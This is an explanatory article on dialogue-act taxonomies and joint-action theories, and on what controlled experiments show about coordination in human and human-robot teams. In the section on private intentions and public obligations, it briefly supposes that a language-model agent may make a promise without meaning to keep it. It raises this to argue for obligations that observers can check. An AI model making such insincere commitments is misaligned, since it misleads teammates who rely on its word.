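# Dialogue acts in human and human-AI teams: what they show about coordination, and how they can train and test cooperative agents

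## What dialogue acts are and how team talk is coded

A dialogue act is what a speaker does with an utterance, such as informing ("The pump is off"), asking ("Is the pump off?") or promising ("I'll switch the pump off"). Researchers label each utterance in a recorded conversation using a taxonomy (or tagset), which is a list of defined dialogue acts with rules for assigning them. Linguists and builders of spoken dialogue systems developed the best-known taxonomies. These taxonomies are useful for studying teams because crews, control room staff and project groups coordinate much of their work by talking.

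Baker, Schaefer and Hill (2019), in *Teamwork and Communication Methods and Metrics for Human–Autonomy Teaming*, a US Army Research Laboratory report, define team communication as the exchange of information between two or more members through verbal or nonverbal channels. They extend the definition to exchanges between people and autonomous machines. Once researchers have labelled a transcript with dialogue acts, they can count how often a crew asks, promises or refuses, compare strong crews with weak ones, and count the same acts in an artificial teammate's messages. The usefulness of these counts depends on how the labels relate to what team members do. When someone says "okay", the others want to know whether that person will now act, and it is far from clear that a label can tell them.

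### From speech acts to dialogue acts

The idea that talking is a way of acting comes from philosophy. In their textbook chapter *Conversation and its Structure*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) trace it to Wittgenstein and credit J. L. Austin with developing it in *How to Do Things with Words* (1962). Austin distinguished three parts of a speech event. Suppose an operator says "The tank is nearly full" and a colleague reaches for the valve. The locutionary act is producing the words, and the illocutionary act, which later writers usually call the "speech act", is warning the colleague. The perlocutionary effect is the colleague's reaching for the valve, which depends on the hearer as much as on the speaker. John Searle built Austin's idea into a general theory and sorted illocutionary acts into five classes: representatives (claims about how things are), directives (attempts to get the hearer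 to act), commissives (commitments to a course of action), expressives (such as thanks and apologies) and declarations (statements that bring about what they describe, such as "You're fired").

Dialogue acts still treat an utterance as an action, but researchers define them to fit recorded conversation. Bunt, in *The DIT++ taxonomy for functional dialogue markup* (2009), splits a dialogue act into a semantic content (the information involved) and a communicative function (how the listener is meant to use that information). His example is "Do you know what time it is?" A listener who takes it as a question learns that the speaker does not know the time and would like to. A listener who has arrived late may take it as a reproach, and then learns that the speaker does know the time. A dialogue act with content *c* and function *f* is written *f(c)*, an operation that turns the listener's information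 state *s* into a new state *s′*. The definition covers what a listener who understands correctly comes to believe, not what the speaker does afterwards.

Labelling in context also means that one utterance often gets several labels. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin's chapter, a travel agent hears that a client needs to travel in May and replies, "And, what day in May did you want to travel?" She is asking a question, and by repeating "in May" she is also showing that she heard the client's previous answer. This is part of grounding, the process of establishing that speakers have understood each other. Bunt reports that when coders divide spoken dialogue into very small segments, each segment has 3.7 functions on average, even when the speakers cannot see each other.

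### Coding a transcript

Coders first have to decide what counts as one utterance. In *Draft of DAMSL* (1997), the manual for a much-used taxonomy, Allen and Core start a new unit wherever the speaker's intention changes. "I'll take the book but not the review" is therefore two units, one accepting part of an offer and one rejecting the rest. Shriberg, Dhillon and colleagues, who labelled 75 real research meetings for *The ICSI Meeting Recorder Dialog Act (MRDA) Corpus* (2004), also used pauses and intonation to divide the talk. Where a speaker ran two acts together, their coders put a bar between them so that later researchers could split the unit or leave it whole. The number of requests a team is reported to have made in an hour therefore depends partly on how the coders divided the talk.

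Once the units are fixed, coders label them, mostly by applying simple tests. Allen and Core count an utterance as a statement if someone could sensibly reply "That's not true", and as an attempt to influence the listener if someone could sensibly reply "I can't do that". They acknowledge that neither test is perfect. For example, "There's an engine at Avon" may be a hint to use the engine, even though "I can't do that" would be an odd reply.

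The last step is to link each response to what it responds to. Conversation analysts call many of these links adjacency pairs, in which a first move creates an expectation of a certain kind of second move. A question calls for an answer, and a proposal calls for acceptance or rejection. The two moves need not be next to each other. In one of Allen and Core's examples, a planner says "We could use that train", the partner asks whether that means the one at Dansville, the planner says yes, and only then does the partner say "Okay". The coder links this "Okay" to all three earlier utterances, because the partner has accepted using the train at Dansville and no single utterance contains that whole proposal. Anyone checking later whether a speaker did what they agreed to has to piece together the agreement in the same way.

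Replies are harder to link to what they answer when a group is talking. In a half-minute excerpt from Shriberg and colleagues, one speaker has exchanges with two others, interruptions cut off nine of the nineteen utterances, and about a third of the words overlap with somebody else's. Their coders gave both halves of a pair the same number, so a reply stays linked to its question whatever comes between them. Typed conversation can also make linking harder, because one message may contain several things to respond to. In another of Allen and Core's examples, where two people furnish a room over typed messages, one message includes an apology and an offer of a lamp, and the answer responds to each separately.

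Shriberg and colleagues' coders needed about three hours to label ten minutes of meeting. At that rate, labelling the 72 hours of speech in the collection takes roughly 1,300 hours.

### The main taxonomies

DAMSL stands for Dialog Act Markup in Several Layers. Allen and Core wrote it for conversations in which two people solve a problem together, and many of their examples come from TRAINS, a task in which partners plan how to move engines, boxcars and oranges between towns. They meant it as a shared set of top-level categories that each project would refine. One layer records whether an utterance was intelligible and complete. Another, the information level, separates talk about the task ("Is there a train at Avon?") from talk about how to go about the task ("Let's work on getting the train to Avon first") and talk that keeps the conversation going ("Sorry?"). A third layer, forward-looking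 functions, records how an utterance affects what comes next, for example by making a claim, asking a question, giving a directive, making an offer or committing the speaker to something. The fourth, backward-looking functions, records how an utterance responds to what came before, by accepting, rejecting or answering it, or by signalling whether the speaker has understood.

Harry Bunt's DIT++ grew out of his Dynamic Interpretation Theory and adopted some act types from DAMSL. It codes utterances along ten dimensions, each an aspect of conversation that people can address independently of the others. The dimensions are the task itself, feedback on one's own understanding, feedback on the other person's understanding, contact, turn-taking, timing, the structure of the discussion, editing one's own speech, helping or correcting the partner's speech, and social obligations such as thanks. An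 utterance gets at most one function in each dimension.

Petukhova and Bunt (2009), in *Dimensions of communication*, object that DAMSL's groupings are not dimensions in this sense. DAMSL puts asking and stating in separate groupings, so a coder could mark one utterance as doing both, but a speaker cannot ask whether something is true and assert it at the same time. In DIT++, questions, statements, requests and offers are general-purpose functions, and the dimension records what they are about. "Please repeat that" is a request about feedback, while "Close the valve" is a request about the task. The difference matters in team research because a crew on a bad radio channel will make many requests of the first kind. DAMSL's information level allows a similar separation, so the scheme is less deficient on this point than the objection might suggest.

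In 2008, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) began developing an international standard for dialogue act annotation, ISO 24617-2, starting from DIT++ and a simplified version of it. Petukhova and Bunt compared 18 existing schemes for the project and recommended eight core dimensions, merging the two kinds of feedback and leaving contact optional. ISO's *Language resource management* (2020) contains the standard's second edition, the current one, which Bunt, Petukhova and colleagues presented in *The ISO Standard for Dialogue Act Annotation, Second Edition* (2020).

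The usual reference for coding group talk is the meeting-recorder tagset of Shriberg and colleagues. They adapted it from *Switchboard SWBD-DAMSL Shallow-Discourse-Function Annotation*, an extension of DAMSL for telephone conversations. Every unit gets one of 11 general tags, such as statement or yes/no question, and as many of 39 specific tags as apply. In one example, a researcher remarks that you can't just print the values out and look at them, and a colleague answers "not unless you had a lot of time". The coder marks the answer as a statement, a partial rejection and a joke. The tagset also has labels that two-person schemes hardly need, such as those for trying to grab the floor and for holding on to it.

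This tag set is less suited to studying who agrees to do what. One tag covers both accepting a proposal and answering "yes" to a factual question, and another covers both rejecting a proposal and answering "no". Commitments have their own tag, but it makes up only 0.24 percent of the 180,218 tags, or about six commitments per hour of meeting. Acknowledgments are about seventeen times as common, and the "uh-huh" of a listener who doesn't want the floor, which has a separate tag, is more common still. The speakers were academics discussing speech recognition, and a flight crew may well make commitments more often. Still, a researcher who wants to know what becomes of commitments could label a great deal of talk and find few cases.

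### The acts that matter most in teams

Seven acts recur in studies of people working together. For each act, the table gives a plain definition, the nearest DAMSL tag and the DIT++ condition for using it. The conditions come from *DIT++ Taxonomy of dialogue acts* (2010), which defines each function by what the speaker wants, believes or commits to doing.

| Act | What the speaker does | DAMSL tag | Condition in DIT++ |
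|---|---|---|---|
| Status report | Tells teammates the state of the task, the world or the speaker's own work | Assert | Wants the listener to know something, and believes it correct |
| Request | Asks a teammate to act | Action-directive | Wants the listener to act, if the listener consents, and assumes the listener can |
| Suggestion | Puts an action forward as possibly useful | Open-option | Wants the listener to know that an action looks promising for some goal |
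| Commitment | Binds the speaker to a future action | Commit, or Offer if it depends on the listener's agreement | Undertakes to act |
| Acceptance | Agrees to a proposal or request | Accept | For a request: undertakes to do as asked, without conditions |
| Rejection | Refuses a proposal, request or claim | Reject | For a request: undertakes not to do as asked |
| Acknowledgment | Signals that a message was heard or understood | Acknowledge | Has perceived, and perhaps interpreted, the last utterance |

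DAMSL and DIT++ have no separate tag for status reports. To count them, researchers have to pick them out of the statements by subject matter, and statements are the largest class (68 percent of the general tags in the meeting recordings).

Allen and Core's category for commitments covers both "I promise that I'll be there" and "Maybe I'll come to your party", with no tag to distinguish firm commitments from weak ones. Coders had trouble with the category from the start. MATE's *Supported Coding Schemes*, a European survey of annotation methods, reports a Cohen's kappa of only 0.15 for commitments on an early set of DAMSL dialogues. Kappa measures agreement between labellers, corrected for chance, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement.

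Under the DIT++ definitions, accepting a request commits the person who accepts, but accepting an offer commits the person who made the offer. If Ben asks "Shall I close it?" and Ana says "Okay", Ben is now committed to closing it. Counting each person's acceptances to measure how much they have agreed to do would therefore credit some of the work to the wrong people.

### Three readings of "okay"

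The same word can have several of these functions, and coders tell them apart mainly by the surrounding dialogue. In Allen and Core's examples, "okay" after "tell me if the route gets too long" is a commitment. After "boxcars don't travel by themselves" it is an acceptance, because the listener takes the claim as true and there is nothing to carry out. When one partner says "Take the Avon train to Dansville" and the other replies "Okay. But wouldn't using the Bath train be faster?", the "okay" is only an acknowledgment, because the second partner has understood the instruction but not yet agreed to it.

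In that last case, the coder has to read the sentence after the "okay" to label the "okay" itself. If the partner had stopped there, the natural label would have been commitment. A teammate who has to respond on the spot, human or machine, often can't look ahead the way a coder with the whole transcript can. When even the transcript leaves doubt, Allen and Core have coders mark the acknowledgment as certain and the acceptance with a question mark.

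Novick and Sutton (1994), in *Acknowledgment Acts in Task-Oriented Dialogue*, studied acknowledgments such as "okay", "uh huh", "right" and "got it" in telephone calls in which 21 people asked for driving directions from a person playing the part of a computer system. They found 1,107 acknowledgments in 2,499 turns and identified eleven functions. An acknowledgment may show only that the speaker heard, or also that they understood, or also that they agree, which after a request includes the intention to comply. After a plain piece of information, they add, agreement is difficult to tell from understanding. Several other functions help manage the conversation, such as inviting the other person to go on or marking an exchange as finished. Of the 1,074 acknowledgments that they could analyse, 605 were the second half of an adjacency pair, 392 came after a pair was already complete, and 77 stood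 outside any pair.

"Okay" does not even guarantee understanding. One caller, told to go north on Speer Boulevard, answered "Okay. I want to go right on Speer?" The correct turn was left. Novick and Sutton call this partial understanding, because the caller knew he had been given a direction but had the particulars wrong. If he had not asked, he would have driven the wrong way, and the transcript would show only an instruction followed by an "okay".

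DIT++ offers the clearest way to distinguish the possible meanings of "okay." It defines five levels at which a listener can process an utterance: attending to it, perceiving the words, interpreting them, evaluating them against what the listener already knows, and executing, which for a request means performing the action. A listener can say "okay" to report success at any of these levels, and the taxonomy has a separate label for positive feedback that leaves the level unspecified. That label is probably the most accurate one for a large share of the okays in team transcripts.

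### One exchange coded three ways

Besides general taxonomies, team researchers use two narrower codings. In the first, they record whether people push information (give it unasked) or pull it (ask for it). In the second, they mark closed-loop communication, in which one person calls something out, another repeats it back, and the first confirms. The invented exchange below shows how the codings differ. Ana sits at the control panel of a pumping station, and Ben is outside among the valves with a radio. Numbers in brackets link a response to the line it answers, and a question mark means the coder was unsure.

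| Line | Who | Words | General taxonomy (DAMSL) | Push and pull | Closed loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana | Tank two is ninety percent full. | Assert | Push | Call-out |
| 2 | Ben | Okay. | Acknowledge (1), Accept (1)? | – | No read-back |
| 3 | Ana | Close valve four. | Action-directive | – | Call-out |
| 4 | Ben | Valve four, will do. | Repeat-rephrase (3), Accept (3), Commit | – | Read-back |
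| 5 | Ana | Correct. | Acknowledge (4) | – | Confirmation |
| 6 | Ben | What's the pressure on the main line? | Info-request | Pull | – |
| 7a | Ana | Six bar. | Assert, Answer (6) | Reply to a pull | – |
| 7b | Ana | We could open the bypass as well. | Open-option | Push | Call-out |
| 8 | Ben | Okay. | Acknowledge (7b), Accept (7b)?, Commit? | – | No read-back |

DAMSL gives the fullest record. It separates Ben's promise on line 4 from his "Okay" on line 8, which may not be a promise. Ana's "we" left it unclear who would open the bypass, so even if Ben agrees that opening it is a good idea, he may be expecting Ana to do it from the panel. The question marks record this doubt but do not resolve it. The tags also don't show whether any of the talk was useful or timely. Line 1, for example, is an Assert whether Ana spoke up with ten minutes to spare or ten seconds.

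The push-and-pull coding reduces the exchange to two pushes, one pull and a reply. It is quick to do and directly relevant to whether Ana anticipates what Ben needs to know. But it doesn't record line 4, the only clear promise in the exchange, and it handles refusals even worse. If Ben had answered line 7b with "The bypass is leaking", a DAMSL coder would mark the answer as both a statement and a rejection, while a push-and-pull coder would just add one more push. The pair would then look more forthcoming when they were disagreeing.

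Under closed-loop coding, Ana made three call-outs and the pair closed one loop. The coding rightly marks line 8 as a weak point, because nobody has repeated what is to be opened or by whom. It also marks line 2 as a lapse, although Ana had asked for nothing there and a plain "Okay" may have been enough.

A researcher can recover most of the two narrow codings from the DAMSL labels and the links between them. For example, an Assert that answers no question is a push, and a call-out followed by a linked Repeat-rephrase and a linked Acknowledge is a closed loop. The DAMSL labels can't be recovered from the narrow codings. The narrow codings are still useful because they take less work and give coders fewer fine distinctions to disagree about.

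None of the three columns shows whether valve four is shut. The loop closed on line 5, when Ana confirmed Ben's words, but he may not have started the task by then. If he had later radioed "Valve four is shut", that line would be coded as an Assert, a push and a new call-out, and none of these labels would link it to his promise on line 4. To learn whether Ben kept that promise, a researcher needs a timed record of the valve's position to compare with the transcript.

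## What theories of joint action say a message must do

Theories of joint action address why Ana needed Ben's word and what he owed her once he had given it. A timed record of the valve would show only whether he kept it. Joint intention theory, which the computer scientists Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque developed around 1990, derives what people have to tell each other from what it means to share a commitment. Grounding theory, which the psychologist Herbert Clark and his colleagues developed, explains how speakers establish that they have understood each other.

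### Why a convoy needs signals

*On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) begins with one driver leading another home until the follower recognises the way. Suppose each driver intends to do their part as long as the other does, and each knows this about the other. The arrangement is still fragile. If the leader realises that he doesn't know where the follower lives, he has to give up leading her there and is free to speed off. If the follower recognises her own street, she has what she wanted and may pull over to enjoy the view. Even if neither happens, each driver knows that it could, so when the follower stops with engine trouble, the leader may conclude that she now knows the way and drive on.

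What the drivers lack is a joint persistent goal. The definition relies on mutual belief, which means that both people believe something, each believes that the other believes it, and so on without end. Two people have a joint persistent goal to achieve *p*, for a reason *q*, when:

- they mutually believe that *p* is not yet true;
- they mutually believe that both of them want *p* to become true;
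- they go on mutually believing that each has *p* as a "weak goal", until they mutually believe that *p* is true, that *p* can never be true, or that *q* no longer holds.

Someone has *p* as a weak goal if they are still pursuing it, or if they have learned that it is true or impossible and want to make that a mutual belief. *Toward a semantics for an agent communications language* (Smith and Cohen, 1996) adds the case where the person has learned that *q*, their reason for pursuing *p*, no longer holds and wants to make that a mutual belief.

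The weak goal fixes a problem with a simpler definition, in which both people had to keep wanting *p* until they mutually believed it was achieved or impossible. Someone who privately discovers that *p* is impossible stops wanting it before the other person knows. The simpler definition therefore works only where nobody can make a private discovery, which excludes most teams.

The duty to notify follows from the corrected definition. Suppose Ana and Ben have a joint persistent goal of shutting valve four, and Ben finds that the valve's stem has snapped.

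1. Ben now believes that nobody can shut the valve. In this theory people don't pursue what they believe impossible, so he drops the goal.
2. Ana doesn't know about the stem, so the two of them have no mutual belief that the goal is impossible. Until they do, Ben must still have it as a weak goal.
3. He is no longer pursuing the goal, and he doesn't believe the valve is shut. The only kind of weak goal left to him is wanting Ana and himself to mutually believe that the valve can't be shut.
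4. He goes on wanting this until they do believe it. Unless Ana can see the valve for herself, he has to tell her.

If Ben had shut the valve, the same steps would require him to report it. Smith and Cohen's extra case would also require him to report that the valve no longer mattered if he had learned that another crew had drained the tank.

Ana also has a less intuitive duty not to drop the goal merely because she suspects that Ben has. Levesque and colleagues argue that her persistence is rational because she can count on Ben to tell her if she is wasting her time, and because the joint effort would collapse if everybody quit at the first doubt. *Teamwork* (Cohen and Levesque, 1991) describes this as a trade in which members accept the overhead of acting jointly and in return can share the work in a way that survives some failures and misunderstandings.

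When people carry out an action together, such as lifting something heavy, they must mutually believe throughout that they are doing it. Levesque and colleagues therefore expect a signal such as "Ready" at the start, further signals when turns change, and an occasional "uh-huh" to maintain that mutual belief. In *Confirmations and Joint Action* (1991), Cohen and Levesque use this reasoning to explain why people confirm so much in task dialogue. They argue that theories based on individual plans cannot explain this alone.

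### How a request and its answer form a team

Smith and Cohen used the theory to define messages between software agents. They treat every message as an attempt in which the sender wants one result and is committed to getting at least a minimum result. When Ana asks Ben to close valve four, she wants him to close it because she asked. If he knocked it shut by accident, her request would not have succeeded. The minimum result is that Ben believes they mutually believe she wants this. She has to try again if he seems not to have heard her, but not if he refuses.

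Ana's request commits her before Ben replies. Smith and Cohen assume that speakers are sincere, so Ana really has the goal she has just made public, and with it the duty to tell Ben if anything changes. If Ben accepts, he announces a matching goal. They then mutually believe that the valve is still open, that both want it closed, and that each has the weak goal. This gives them a joint persistent goal, and Smith and Cohen count any group that has one as a team. If Ben refuses, he announces that he will never take on the goal. Ana can then drop her goal of having Ben close the valve, because it is now impossible, and no team forms.

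| Event | What Ana owes Ben | What Ben owes Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Ana asks Ben to close the valve | To tell him if the request lapses | Nothing |
| Ben accepts | The same | To close it, or tell her why he has stopped trying |
| Ben refuses instead | Nothing | Nothing |
| Having accepted, Ben reports the valve closed | To settle with him whether it is closed | To settle with her that it is closed |
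| Ana replies that she believes him | Nothing | Nothing |

The last two rows show one use of "okay". Ben's report ends the work, but the pair still have to establish that both of them know it is finished, and Ana's reply does that. Smith and Cohen compared their derivation with Winograd and Flores's well-known diagram of conversations about requests. They found some of its steps correct, some wrong and others missing. In one of the wrong steps, the requester formally withdraws the request after a refusal, when there is nothing left to withdraw.

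A refusal does not settle whether the requested action will be done. If Ana asks a teammate to close a valve and he refuses, she may still want it closed and find someone else to do it. Smith, Cohen and colleagues (1998), in *Designing conversation policies using joint intention theory*, point out that the teammate who refused could also close it anyway, since nothing in the meaning of a refusal rules this out. They also show that acknowledging a piece of information creates no new commitment for either side, so in this respect an acknowledgment is no different from silence.

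Offers can be less binding. In one of Smith and colleagues' examples, a bystander sees someone struggling with packages, says "Let me help you" and reaches for the door without waiting for a reply. The bystander could give up without telling anyone. Such an offer is good enough when people can see each other or when failure would do little harm, but it is a poor way to arrange a long or expensive job. In KAoS, the agent system they analysed, an offer commits the agent making it only once the recipient accepts, and silence past a time limit counts as a refusal.

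### How much evidence of understanding is enough

These derivations assume that messages get through. Over a bad radio channel, Ben's acceptance might get lost, so Ana confirms that she heard it. Her confirmation might get lost too, so Ben can't be sure that she knows he is coming, and each further confirmation leaves its sender unsure whether it arrived. Levesque and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that team members can always reach mutual belief. Friedenberg and Halpern (2023), in *Joint Behavior and Common Belief*, show by example that people can act jointly without it. They propose a weaker condition, "action-stamped" common belief, and prove that it is in a sense both necessary and sufficient for joint behaviour. Each person must still have beliefs about the others' beliefs, and so on without end, but only when that person acts, so the team members need not all hold these beliefs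 at the same moment.

In grounding theory, speakers have a more practical goal. They aim for a mutual belief that the listener has understood "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes" (Clark and Schaefer, 1989, *Contributing to Discourse*). Uttering a sentence only presents it for consideration. It becomes a contribution to the conversation once the listener gives adequate evidence of having understood it. Clark and Schaefer call this second phase "acceptance", by which they mean accepting an utterance as understood, not agreeing to a proposal.

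In one of their recorded examples, a man asks how much time Norman gets off work. His partner says "pardon", the man repeats the question, and the partner answers "oh, only Friday and Monday". The content of that answer is evidence that the partner understood the question. If the partner had replied "about six hundred pounds a month", the man would have known at once that he had been misunderstood.

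Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, list three common kinds of positive evidence that a message has been understood: an acknowledgment, a relevant next turn (such as an answer that fits the question), and continued attention. Conversations don't get stuck in endless confirmation because the last two need no separate confirmation. People demand more evidence when details matter. Callers to British directory enquiries, for example, repeated the number back to the operator more than 70 percent of the time. A crew's read-back of an instruction is the same technique and is worthwhile for the same reason.

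How people ground their talk also depends on how much effort it takes. Clark and Brennan argue that partners try to minimise their combined effort, and that each medium makes some kinds of work harder. On the telephone a listener can say a well-timed "okay" with almost no effort, while someone typing "okay" may interrupt the other typist. They cite a study by Cohen in which tutors explained how to assemble a pump. Tutors on the telephone first got the student to identify a part, waited for a "yep", and then said what to do with it. Tutors at a keyboard put the part and the instruction into one message. Brennan, in *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers*, makes the same point about email, where people ground larger chunks at a time than in speech. If a typed transcript contains fewer acknowledgments, the medium may therefore be the reason, rather than anything about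 the team.

The meaning of silence also depends on the medium. A speaker can see a listener's blank look across a table, but an unanswered email may mean that the recipient never got it, didn't read it, didn't understand it or chose not to reply.

The two theories are compatible. *Preliminaries to a Collaborative Model of Dialog* treats conversation as a joint activity in which the speakers have at least a joint commitment to understand one another. This commitment explains why people ask for clarification and why they don't just walk away.

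### What the theories predict about team talk

If team members have a duty to notify, status reports should cluster around the times when a member learns that a goal is achieved, impossible or no longer worth pursuing. Reports spread evenly over time, regardless of what was happening in the task, would count against the theory. To test this, a researcher needs to know when each member could have learned that the goal's status had changed, and a transcript alone rarely shows that. Members who can see the change don't need a report, so a lack of reports in a control room with shared displays would not count against the theory.

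An unanswered request should leave no shared commitment. Ana would still have a goal and a duty to notify, but Ben would owe her nothing. It can be hard to tell whether a request has been answered, though. *Redundancy in Collaborative Dialogue* (Walker, 1992) found that people solving problems together often don't say whether they accept or reject a proposal, so the speaker has to infer it. Ben might accept by starting to turn the valve, for example. The prediction is more likely to hold for requests that get neither a reply nor an action in response. *The agreement process* (Di Eugenio, Jordan and colleagues), a study of pairs furnishing a room over a computer link, treats joint commitment as the outcome of a dialogue process, which suggests looking beyond the single line after a request.

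Skilled teams may also need fewer words. Partners who have built up common ground can refer to things briefly and need less evidence that they have understood each other. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992) report that experiments had confirmed the collaborative theory's predictions for repeated references to the same objects and for partners with unequal expertise. Those experiments were about referring to things, so extending them to whole teams is a reasonable guess. Joint intention theory also limits how much a team can leave unsaid, because however skilled Ana is, she still has to be told that a valve stem has snapped. Experienced crews would probably cut explanations and clarifying questions before they cut reports of unexpected changes. A total word count would not show this difference, or distinguish a crew that has no need to talk from one that has stopped coordinating.

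### Private intentions and public obligations

The main objection to joint intention theory is that nobody can check it from messages alone. It defines commitment by what people believe and want, but a transcript contains only what they said. Ben's "will do" looks the same whether or not he intends to close the valve. Smith and Cohen infer the commitment from the words by assuming the speaker is sincere, which is what an observer would want to test. The problem is worse with software, because two programs can send identical messages without storing anything that people would agree to call a belief or an intention.

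The theory also has trouble with broken promises. Suppose Ben meant what he said and then changed his mind. Smith and Cohen concede in a footnote that one would like to say he violated the joint commitment, but that under their model there never was one. This nearly rules out using the theory to count broken commitments, since each one would drop out of the count as soon as it was broken. Levesque and colleagues also acknowledge that their account offers no way to recognise a true commitment or avoid deception.

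The usual reply is to treat commitment as a public obligation. A bidder at an auction owes the price whether or not they meant to pay, because the bid creates the debt. *Communication languages for multiagent systems* applies this approach to software agents, defining messages by the agents' social state instead of their mental states. On this view, Ben's "will do" creates an obligation to Ana. He meets it by closing the valve, and he breaks it if he neither closes the valve nor does anything that would excuse him, unless Ana releases him. An observer with the messages and a record of the valve can check all of this without knowing what Ben was thinking. The public account is therefore a much better basis for scoring a teammate, especially a language-model agent, which may make a promise without planning to carry it out.

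The public account has problems too. It doesn't make the duty to notify part of the definition of a commitment, so a team has to adopt that duty as a rule. Somebody also has to decide which words create an obligation, and "okay" is still ambiguous. "Will do" also sets no deadline. If the valve is still open ten minutes later, Ben may have broken his promise or may still be walking to the valve, and an observer can't tell which until the team has settled how long he had.

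## Controlled experiments with human teams

Grounding theory allows skilled teams to talk less, while joint intention theory requires them to keep reporting what their teammates can't see. To find out what good teams do, researchers have given several teams the same task in a laboratory or simulator and compared the messages of successful and less successful teams. Many of these studies use a distinction from Entin and Serfaty's 1999 paper on adaptive team coordination. In explicit coordination, people pass on information and resources because someone asked for them. In implicit coordination, they anticipate what a teammate will need and supply it unasked. Entin and Serfaty found that teams that moved towards implicit coordination as time pressure rose finished their tasks faster, and that under a heavy workload more implicit coordination was associated with fewer errors.

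Implicit coordination in this sense can involve plenty of talk, so the name is slightly misleading. For example, Ana coordinates implicitly when she tells Ben, without being asked, that tank two is ninety percent full.

### A search for coloured blocks

In the 2016 doctoral thesis *Anticipatory communication strategies for human robot team coordination*, Butchibabu studied which kinds of unrequested information are associated with good performance. Thirteen teams of four steered simulated robots through nine rooms, looking for coloured blocks to carry to a drop zone. Players could see only the blocks in their current room and couldn't see where their teammates were. Boards separated the players and they had to stay silent, so they communicated by picking a preset message from a menu, filling in a room or a colour, and sending it to one teammate or to everyone.

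The easiest task required six blue blocks. A harder one required sixteen blocks in two alternating sequences, with each player responsible for one colour. The most complex required six blocks of five colours in a fixed, irregular order. Across the three tasks, the average time per block rose from 15.3 seconds to 20.7 and then 26.3, and messages per block rose from 1.4 to 2.4 and then 3.4. A raw count of messages therefore depends on the task as well as the team.

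Two researchers sorted the messages into three categories: explicit, deliberative and reactive. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.89. Explicit messages were commands and requests for information, such as "Where are you?" Butchibabu divided unrequested messages into deliberative ones, about blocks the team still needed ("Room A2 contains a yellow block"), and reactive ones, which gave other status updates ("I am in Room A1").

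The thesis describes deliberative messages as information about goals, but its coding rule is looser. "I just dropped off a yellow block" counts as deliberative, although it reports a finished action and doesn't indicate what the speaker will do next. Under DAMSL, both kinds of message would mostly be Asserts. A teammate who reads "I have a yellow block" will reasonably expect the sender to deliver it, but the sender hasn't promised to.

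The analysis compared the five fastest teams with the five slowest and left out the three in between. It tested five predictions, and several of them failed on at least one task:

| Prediction | Six blue blocks | Sixteen blocks, two sequences | Six blocks, five colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast teams send more unrequested information | No significant difference | Yes (p < .01) | Yes (p = .013) |
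| Slow teams send more commands and requests | No difference reported | No difference reported | No difference reported |
| Fast teams have a higher anticipation ratio | No difference reported | Yes (p < .01) | Yes (p = .012) |
| Fast teams send more deliberative messages | No difference reported | No difference reported | Yes (p = .039) |
| Slow teams send more reactive messages | Yes (p < .01) | No difference reported | No difference reported |

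The main finding is that the fast teams sent deliberative messages at a higher rate on the most complex task. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the p-value of .039 is above the significance threshold of .017, which the analysis lowered from .05 to correct for multiple comparisons.

Comparing message rates can also mislead, because a team that finishes sooner has a higher rate for the same number of messages. The reported averages, about 0.1 unrequested messages and 0.01 explicit ones, appear to be per second. If two teams each send twelve messages about needed blocks, and one finishes in 120 seconds and the other in 200, their rates are 0.10 and 0.06. Counting messages per delivered block would have avoided this problem.

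Luck could also produce this pattern. A player can announce a yellow block only after finding one, so a team that happens to search the right rooms first has more to announce and finishes sooner. The comparison of fast and slow teams therefore can't show that sending more deliberative messages would speed a team up. Butchibabu later used the teams' messages to build artificial teammates.

A preset menu is a good way to study which information people choose to pass on. Every team has the same vocabulary, and coders don't have to interpret tone of voice or half-finished sentences, which probably helps explain the high kappa. The method is less suited to studying agreement between teammates, because the coding has no category for accepting, refusing or acknowledging, and using a menu takes more effort than saying "uh-huh". With ten teams, only large differences will stand out, and choosing the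 fastest and slowest makes any difference look larger than it would across all thirteen.

### The anticipation ratio

The anticipation ratio divides a team's messages by its requests, and a higher value is supposed to mean that members supply more information before anyone has to ask. Both counts cover the same period, so finishing early doesn't inflate the ratio the way it inflates a rate. The ratio does depend on whether the message total includes requests. If a team sends 60 messages, 12 of them requests, the ratio is 60/12 = 5 with requests included and 48/12 = 4 without them.

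The ratio is always exactly one higher when the total includes requests than when it leaves them out. This matters when researchers treat a ratio above one as a sign that a team pushes more information than it pulls, because that reading works only if the total leaves requests out. If the total includes them, the ratio can never fall below one, and the break-even point is two. For example, a team that sends 60 messages, 40 of them requests, scores 1.5 even though it sends twice as many requests as other messages. Both versions are undefined for a team that makes no requests.

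Answers and acknowledgments also distort the measure. If a team makes 12 requests, gets 12 answers and says nothing else, its ratio is 2 with requests included, even though nobody has anticipated anything. If the team in the first example also said "okay" 12 times, its ratio would rise from 5 to 6. A researcher who has labelled the dialogue acts can avoid this by dividing the number of unrequested statements alone by the number of requests.

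The ratio is also unstable when requests are rare. At the average rate in the block search, a typical team would have made only one or two explicit requests or commands on the most complex task, so one more could have halved its ratio.

### Commands and hints under time pressure

Unrequested information works better than a command, and Shah (2011), in *Fluid Coordination of Human-Robot Teams*, suggests that this is because commands interrupt people. Someone who gets a command stops what they are doing, turns to the new job and later has to find their place again. By responding at once, they also lose the chance to do the new job when it would cause the least delay, whereas unrequested information lets them choose when to act.

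In an experiment published in 2010, Shah and Cynthia Breazeal had thirty pairs build four structures from toy blocks. One partner could handle only tan blocks and the other only coloured ones, and there were too few blocks to build all four structures at once. Each partner therefore risked sitting idle unless they timed their work to fit the other's. Fifteen pairs, chosen at random, worked against a visible timer and a "best completion time" that was in fact about 20 percent below the fastest time in a pilot study. The other fifteen could take as long as they wanted.

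People nearly always responded to explicit commands immediately, whereas implicit cues, such as a remark or a gesture, seemed to leave the timing of the response open. This is unusually direct evidence that the form of a message helps predict what the listener will do next. It doesn't establish that commands hinder teamwork by interrupting people, since Shah left measuring that effect to later work. The experiment also assigned pairs to time-pressure conditions, not to styles of speaking. People may save commands for urgent matters, so urgency could explain the quick responses just as well as wording.

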